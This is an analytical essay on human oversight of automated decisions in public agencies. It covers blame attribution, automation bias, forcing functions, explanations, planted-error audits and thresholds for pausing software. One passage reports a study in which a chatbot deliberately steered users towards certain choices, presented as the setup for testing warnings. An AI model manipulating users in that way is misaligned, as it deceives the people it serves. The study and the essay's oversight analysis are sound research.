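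Green applies Elish's idea to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit. The police chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed the investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detectives, because they chose to use such a tool. But such a high error rate gave the detectives a strong reason to check the match, so the chief's responsibility does not excuse them.

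A company can also point to its reviewers to defend its software. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth over a tool called nH Predict. The claimants allege that the company knew the tool had a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. The case is ongoing. This is a good defence if the reviewers decided independently, but if they mostly approved the tool's output, their presence makes it harder to hold the company responsible for the tool.

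Elish's examples show that crumple zones occur, but not how often. Elish also describes a case without one, in which a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Leaders also took the blame in some of the government scandals. The Dutch government resigned over childcare benefits, and Tromsø's chief executive stepped down over the invented references. Crumple zones may therefore be most likely soon after an accident, before anyone has investigated the system, and a single wrongful stop may never lead to such an investigation.

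### Whom people blame

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which about 1,800 people considered a two-member bank team whose loan decisions had gone wrong, without being told which member was at fault. Participants held the human 7 to 14 points more responsible on a 100-point scale when the other member was an AI than when both were human. They did so even when they imagined themselves as the human. Participants saw the AI as having less autonomy, which seems to explain the effect.

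People assign blame differently when they know what the machine did. When a person set an innocent goal and an AI chose illegal means to reach it, participants in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) blamed the AI more than the person. Meier, Wylie and Laham likewise found in *Who's to Blame?* that blame depended on whether the human or the machine had broken a norm. These results suggest that people blame the nearest human partly because they lack information about what happened. If so, publishing the software's error rate and the time officials had for each case could make blame fairer.

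Even people who blame the machine must seek compensation from someone else, because the law cannot hold software liable. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to an accidental harm, such as a loss of data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that had deployed the AI and the AI itself, and about 36% assigned some fault to the AI.

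Participants then learned that an AI cannot bear legal fault and were asked to divide the fault again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on how the shift was calculated, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim. In a benefits office, the deployer would be the agency, the user the official and the victim the claimant. None of the four scenarios involved a public body, but the results are a reason to doubt that an agency automatically inherits the blame for its software.

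Experiments on public bodies have produced mixed results on whether using AI reduces blame. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) found that 2,483 participants in the Netherlands held public organisations just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by people. But *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness* (Tao, Wan and Wen, 2025) found that 1,098 Chinese citizens assigned less blame for errors when AI had made or assisted the decision. The studies differ in country and in the kind of error, so neither result reliably indicates public opinion elsewhere.

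The Dutch participants also assigned more responsibility when the organisation had developed the algorithm itself than when it came from outside. An agency could therefore reduce the blame it faces by buying a tool instead of building one, even if the bought tool is no better.

In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked citizens who should answer for decisions that AI supports. The citizens saw the officials who operate a system as more legitimate in this role than its developers or the AI. This is reasonable if citizens want an explanation of their own case, but the operator may be unable to explain why the software matched the wrong records.

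### Hearings, reasons and mercy

Human review can be worth having even when it does not make decisions more accurate. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, give three reasons for it: correcting errors, keeping a person responsible, and empathy. They imagine a teacher who talks to a struggling student and learns that the student has a learning disability or cares for siblings at home. The teacher can then extend a deadline or arrange support. A system that applied fixed standards would grade the same work correctly but would not discover the student's circumstances.

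Suppose a claimant in the benefits office failed to report three months of wages because her child was in hospital. The software is right about the wages, but an official who hears her explanation might still waive the penalty or let her repay slowly. She would also have had a chance to speak, and to receive reasons from someone who could have decided otherwise. Researchers who scored the official only on detecting undeclared income would not measure any of this.

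This is a strong defence of human review, but not of every kind. An official who approves 200 stops a day without opening the files does not give anyone a hearing. Mercy can also be unequal, as it was for white and Black defendants in Virginia.

The defence also does not require a reviewer in every case. An office could let software make routine decisions while giving anyone who objects a proper hearing. Green replies that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for a hearing, and that the harm may be done before they get one. This objection is strongest when the decision cuts off someone's income, though an office could partly address it by holding the hearing before the payment stops.

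Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that the debate about oversight concentrates too much on the professional who uses the system, and that it also matters whether the person affected can understand and question the decision. The claimant may be the only person who knows that the wages are not hers, so a staffed phone line might protect her better than a second official reading the same records.

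### Making the institution justify the tool

Green also argues that human oversight makes flawed tools look acceptable and moves responsibility from agency leaders to frontline staff. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when people raised concerns.

Green finds the same problem in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk tool called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular, because a tool that isn't allowed to change any sentence can't improve sentencing. This is a fair objection to a score with no effect, but the court's broader position is more defensible than Green allows, because a score, like many other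 kinds of evidence, can change the outcome of a close case without being enough to decide it alone.

Green proposes that agencies justify a tool before they use it, starting with a report on whether the decision suits an algorithm. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the tool was. For the rest, the tool's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. In the benefits office, a well-tested program might check whether earnings exceed a threshold, while officials would judge whether a claimant had a good reason for not reporting earnings. Where a decision needs discretion and the tool is trustworthy, people would decide alone unless tests showed that the tool improved their decisions.

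If the agency planned to rely on human review, it would have to show that the review works. Green suggests experiments first with members of the public, to find obvious problems, and then with the officials who would use the tool, followed by monitoring once the tool is in use. The agency would publish its report, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. A 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already works this way for surveillance technology, which city departments cannot use without the city council's approval.

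This proposal would fill the gap in the four-premise argument by making agency leaders answer for choosing the tool and for assuming that officials can check it. But the people who approve the report can also fail as reviewers, as Australia's Ombudsman did with Robodebt. A city council with a long technical report and no independent expert might fail too. The proposal therefore works only if someone outside the agency can test the tool.

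### Who should answer at each level

Suppose that the software stops a payment over a namesake's wages, despite the employer's letter in the file. At each level of automation, different people could have prevented the error:

| Level | Official | Manager | Minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Offers options | Chose to stop the payment without reading the letter | Decided how much time officials have for each case | Set the rules on undeclared earnings |
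| 2. Acts on approval | Approved the stop without reading the letter | Also decided how much work it takes to reject a proposal | Allowed software to propose stops |
| 3. Acts unless vetoed | Did not cancel the stop, if there was time to | Decided how much notice officials get | Allowed stops to take effect without approval |
| 4. Acts, then informs | Could only reverse the stop afterwards | Decided how soon officials look at each stop | Allowed stops before any review |
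| 5. Acts alone | Had no part in the case until the claimant objected | Decided how to test the software and look for errors | Allowed stops without any review |

The official's responsibility shrinks as the level of automation rises because there is less the official could have done. Responsibility should follow the actual level, which may differ from the formal one. If the manager allows ten seconds per case at level two, the official has no more chance of finding the letter than at level five. The official's name is still on the approval, so a moral crumple zone is most likely in such cases.

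The vendor's mistake, matching records by name alone, is the same at every level of automation, but at higher levels fewer people have a chance to catch it before it does harm. The vendor's share of the responsibility also depends on who wrote the matching rule and whether the vendor disclosed its error rate. Nguyen and colleagues note that a 2026 Colorado law divides responsibility for certain discriminatory decisions between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

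The official, the vendor and the minister each answer to someone different. A manager can discipline the official, the agency may be able to sue the vendor, and parliament can question the minister. A tribunal can restore the claimant's payment. But parliament can only ask about a pattern of errors if it learns of one. Under Robodebt, a claimant could win at a tribunal, in a decision that was never published, without anyone having to answer for the rule that produced her debt.

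## Measures against the biases and their measured effects

Agencies can try to prevent wrongful stops by changing what officials see, what they must do before approving a recommendation, or how many cases they handle. Experiments on such measures have had mixed results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* counts seven positive effects on whether people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice, five negative ones, and six results with no explicit effect.

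The measures address different biases and work at different levels of automation:

| Measure | Bias it mainly addresses | Levels where an agency can use it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the advice | Anchoring | One and two, and three if the deadline allows | Officials work through each file unaided |
| Forced reflection | Automation bias | One to three | Slower and more complicated work |
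| Accountability for accuracy | Complacency | One to three | Officials may protect themselves instead |
| Training with visible failures | Complacency, automation bias | One to four | Training time, and possibly too much distrust |
| Explanations and confidence displays | Automation bias, algorithm aversion | One to four | More to read, and sometimes more trust in wrong advice |
| Caseload limits | Complacency | One to four | More staff or fewer decisions |

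At level four, these measures can only help officials correct errors afterwards, and at level five they do not apply.

### Judging first and forced reflection

In the Spanish experiments on criminal cases, recording a judgement before seeing the advice did not reliably protect people from wrong advice. Romeo and Conti report that Cabitza and colleagues found that radiologists and cardiologists who judged first sometimes clung to their own answer when the AI disagreed, and came to trust the AI too much when it agreed. Seeing the AI's answer first improved accuracy, but it also made the AI's wrong answers more influential.

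Having officials judge each case before they see the software's advice also uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save. An office could lose less time by initially hiding the advice in only a random tenth of cases. This would show how far officials move towards the software's answer, but it would not protect claimants in the other nine tenths.

Judging first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick judgement and makes people think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists, pause before a diagnosis, or have to name an alternative.

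Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing steps with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the pictures. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately with an explanation, and in one version also a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Others had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first. These are the results for choosing which ingredient to remove:

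| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps reduced overreliance by a quarter, but on questions where the AI was wrong, participants still did much worse than people without AI. The effects of the three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer judging first over a 30-second wait.

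Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from roughly 72% to 67% on the questions where the AI was right. That drop could be due to chance. Even if it is real, a benefits office might accept it to prevent more benefits from being wrongly stopped.

Participants rated the AI as more complex when they had to take a forcing step. Romeo and Conti report that participants also trusted the versions without one more, and preferred them, but neither difference was significant in the original results. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most from the forcing steps, so the officials who most need these steps might benefit least from them.

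Later tests have been less encouraging. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that deliberately steered them towards certain choices. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced the share of choices that followed the chatbot from 71.7% to 53.7%. Participants who also had to write a reply to the warning did not differ significantly from those who received no warning. Groups of only 30 people are too small to establish that writing the reply made the warning less effective, but the results give no support for requiring a reply. The paper also cites research in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias in AI-assisted decisions.

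Warnings may work better when they appear only in doubtful cases. In Skitka's second flight experiment, adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no significant difference. A benefits office could write a second program that warns officials about doubtful recommendations, but that program would make mistakes too. The warning program in *AI Watchdog* identified the chatbot's tactics correctly only about 80% of the time. Officials might also stop checking recommendations that came without a warning, and so make new omission errors.

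### Accountability for accuracy

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found less automation bias among participants who were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a smaller experiment in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat. Students whose aid was 60% reliable made more errors than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but this difference disappeared among students held accountable.

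Results with professionals are weaker. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more, but they may already have been more careful people. In Kupfer and colleagues' hiring experiment, which Romeo and Conti summarise, emphasising participants' responsibility did not make them check more thoroughly either. This may be because professionals already feel responsible, so a reminder adds little.

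How an agency holds officials accountable probably matters too. If managers review only overrides, officials can avoid scrutiny by agreeing with the software. Managers could instead review a random sample of all decisions, including those where the official agreed with the software, and ask what evidence the official had looked at. They would need to count both wrongly stopped and wrongly continued payments, or officials would learn to avoid only the error that gets them into trouble.

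### Training in which the tool fails

Officials who have never seen the software fail may not believe a warning that it can. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on a simulated process control system with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some participants experienced missed alarms during training, while the others were only told that failures might occur. The first group later checked for missed alarms more carefully and made fewer omission errors, but did not check the aid's diagnoses more carefully or make fewer commission errors.

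Skitka's students showed the opposite pattern, since training on both types of error reduced only their commission errors. The two experiments used different training and tasks, but both suggest that people do not automatically apply a lesson about one type of error to the other. Training in a benefits office would therefore need to include both wrong recommendations and claims that the software should have flagged.

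People may need more practice at spotting problems that an AI has not flagged. Romeo and Conti cite research by Matzen and colleagues in which people found it harder to notice targets that an AI had missed than to reject its false alarms.

Seeing too many software failures in training could also make officials distrust a good tool. In another experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, people who first saw a system's weaknesses made fewer errors from relying on it but underestimated what it could do. People who first saw its strengths relied on it too much. An office could reduce both problems by including many correct recommendations in training and telling officials how often the software is wrong in real cases.

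### Explanations and confidence displays

An explanation can help an official find an error, but it can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. In a study of 92 radiologists that Romeo and Conti summarise, heatmaps showed which parts of a mammogram had influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, they tended to lead to overdiagnosis, probably because the radiologists focused on the highlighted areas. The overall differences between groups were not significant.

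Changing the length of an explanation does not reliably solve this problem. In a study of 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, simple explanations with little information were especially misleading when the AI was wrong. In a study of hiring decisions with 1,403 participants, complex explanations increased mental effort and made the information harder to process. Adding a language model's analysis of the task may not help either. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), such analysis did not significantly change people's accuracy or how often they followed wrong advice, whether it was shown all at once or in sequence.

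Explanations have worked better when they made the answer easy to check. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and 210 people to correct short texts. Full explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions the most. Partial explanations, which the researchers hoped would make people think for themselves, also helped, but less. Romeo and Conti describe a similar result from a maze study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which an easy explanation could reduce overreliance when the task was hard.

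An official cannot check an explanation such as "high risk because of income pattern" the way people can trace a path to see whether it works. A more useful explanation would be "the name on the wage record matches, but the date of birth does not", with both documents open beside it. But an explanation can cover only the evidence the software uses, so one based on tax records would not reveal an employer's letter that the software never processed.

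Confidence displays have a similar limit. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between explanations with and without a confidence figure. The figure helps only if it is lower when the software is more likely to be wrong. Software that matches wages by name alone might report 98% confidence that it has found undeclared earnings, because nothing in its data indicates that the earnings belong to someone else.

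### Less effort, more time and better review work

Romeo and Conti conclude that agencies should concentrate on the mental effort of checking, because emphasising accountability has little support. In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, participants who checked more thoroughly made more accurate decisions, and participants checked more when the researchers told them that the system could make errors. More checking may not have caused the better decisions, since careful people may also be better at the task, but the result fits the evidence that people accept more wrong advice when verification is hard.

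A benefits office could make recommendations easier to check by showing the wage record and the employer's letter beside each one. But if software chose which documents to show, it could leave out the one that mattered. A fixed rule, such as always showing everything the claimant has sent in the past six months, would reduce that risk.

A well-designed screen helps officials only if they have time to read it. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which 40 people made a judgement, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final decision. The suggestion influenced people more when they had less time for the final decision, while more time beforehand encouraged them to trust their own judgement. The effect depended on the task, and people resisted the AI better in spatial reasoning, even when short of time.

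This experiment did not test a limit on an official's daily caseload, but the staffing such a limit would require is easy to calculate. If a proper review takes ten minutes, an official can complete 45 in a 7.5-hour working day. An office that expects one official to approve 200 stops a day would need four or five officials instead. It could also limit the software to proposing only as many stops as its officials can review, but some overpayments would then go undetected for longer.

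Officials also need a reason to keep paying attention over months. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months. The tutors reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant and gave feedback on at least five a week. They found the work repetitive and did not know whether their feedback had any effect.

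The researchers made six changes for the last few weeks. Tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with colleagues and send messages to students. They also received comments on their feedback, and the researchers revised the AI's instructions once in response to that feedback. Tutors most valued the filter, which made the work more varied, and the sharing page, which gave them a sense of community. They still doubted whether their feedback mattered.

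The study did not measure how many of the AI's errors the tutors found, so it cannot show whether more interesting work leads to better checking. It does suggest that a benefits office should tell officials what happened after they overrode a recommendation and whether anyone fixed the fault. Filters need more caution, because if officials choose the cases they find interesting, the office cannot use their findings to estimate how often the software is wrong.

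### Audits with planted errors

An agency can find out whether its own officials catch errors by mixing cases with known errors into their normal work and counting how many they catch. It cannot learn this from published experiments.

The number of planted cases depends on how precise the result needs to be:

Planted cases = 1.96² × detection rate × (1 − detection rate) ÷ margin of error²

The figure 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. The office does not know the detection rate in advance, so it can use 50%, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of 10 percentage points, the calculation is 3.84 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.01, or about 96 cases. If officials caught 48 of the 96, the office could estimate the detection rate at 50%, with a range of about 40% to 60%.

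Other questions require larger samples:

| What the office wants to know | Cases it needs |
|---|---|
| Detection rate to within 10 points | 96 planted errors |
| Detection rate to within 5 points | 384 planted errors |
| Whether a new measure raises detection from 50% to 60% | About 385 planted errors with the measure and 385 without it, for an 80% chance of noticing the improvement |
| False-alarm rate of about 5%, to within 2 points | About 456 correct recommendations |

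An official who rejected every recommendation would catch all the planted errors, so the office also has to count how often officials overturn advice that an independent check has confirmed (the last row). These mistaken reversals can outnumber the errors that review removes.

Ninety-six cases are enough to assess the office as a whole but not each official. Twelve officials would see eight cases each, far too few to rank them fairly. If the office used the results to punish individuals, officials might also try to spot planted cases instead of real errors.

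Planted errors should resemble the software's real ones, such as wages that belong to a namesake or a claim that it failed to flag, and they need an agreed answer. Tutors in the study by Faas and colleagues gave contradictory feedback because nobody had defined how the assistant should behave, and the researchers note that an interface cannot supply that standard. An office can plant a wage record with the wrong date of birth, but it would be harder to plant an error about whether a claimant had a good excuse.

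The office could also test for other biases by slightly changing the planted cases. To test for anchoring, it could give officials the same payslips with a software estimate of either €600 or €1,200, and compare the figures the officials reach. To test for selective adherence, it could vary the claimant's surname and compare how often officials catch the same error.

The test should not put real claimants at risk. The office can build planted cases from copies of closed files, with invented names and bank details, so that it never inserts an error into a live claim. A marker that officials cannot see should prevent the payment system from stopping money or sending letters in these cases. At level three, the office has to test that the marker works before the first deadline passes. A careful official may telephone the employer, so the number in the file should lead to the audit team.

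The system can reveal each planted error as soon as the official has decided, which gives officials feedback they rarely get from real cases. At ten minutes each, 96 cases would take 16 hours of officials' time, plus the work of preparing them. Planting too many errors would distort the result, because officials who see errors every day are likely to check more than they normally would.

### Monitoring when nobody reviews each case

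At levels four and five, a planted case tests the software instead of the official. In Australia, testing Robodebt with an invented worker who earned wages for six months and was then unemployed for six would have produced a false debt before the first real letter went out. But test cases can reveal only the faults that somebody thinks to look for, so the office also has to examine real decisions.

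The office should choose the decisions it reviews at random and include claims that the software did not flag, or it will never find the people the software missed. To avoid anchoring, the reviewer should decide each case before seeing the software's result. If a group of claimants makes up 2% of cases, a sample of 200 would include about four of them, so the office would need to sample that group separately to learn whether the software treats it worse.

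A review of the file can miss errors in the file itself. Outcome checks gather evidence from elsewhere, for example by asking employers whether they paid the claimant or calling people whose payments stopped. These checks take longer, and some people will be impossible to reach, which may be a sign that letters are going to old addresses.

Appeals provide evidence with little extra work, but they are easy to misread. Suppose the software stops 10,000 payments, 400 claimants object, and 240 of them win. The 60% success rate may overstate the share of all stops that were wrong, because people with strong cases may be more likely to object. Counting only the 240 successful appeals, or 2.4% of stops, could miss errors among claimants who did not object. If the office checked a random 200 of those 9,600 claimants and found 20 wrongful stops, it would estimate 960 errors among them and 1,200 in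 total, or 12% of all stops. A fall in appeals could mean that the software has improved or that fewer people understand the letters.

The office should decide before launch what result will make it switch the software off. Suppose it accepts a wrongful-stop rate of 2%, checks 100 random stops every week, and pauses the software if six or more are wrong. The rule would work as follows, provided that reviewers recognise every error:

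| True share of wrongful stops | Chance of a pause in any one week |
|---|---|
| 2% | About 1.5% |
| 5% | About 38% |
| 10% | About 94% |

The office would pause acceptable software a little less than once a year on average, and would usually catch a serious fault within a week. A rate of 5% would typically take two or three weeks to trigger a pause. A lower threshold would catch that rate sooner but cause more false alarms.

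A threshold also makes it harder for managers to explain away bad results, as Australian officials did for years. But it will have little effect if the person who can switch off the software must also meet its savings target. An agency could give an independent unit the power to switch it off and publish the threshold in the kind of report that Green proposes.

During a pause, payments should continue unless an official decides otherwise. The office will then need people who can work out a claimant's earnings from payslips, so officials should decide some cases by hand even while the software is working well.
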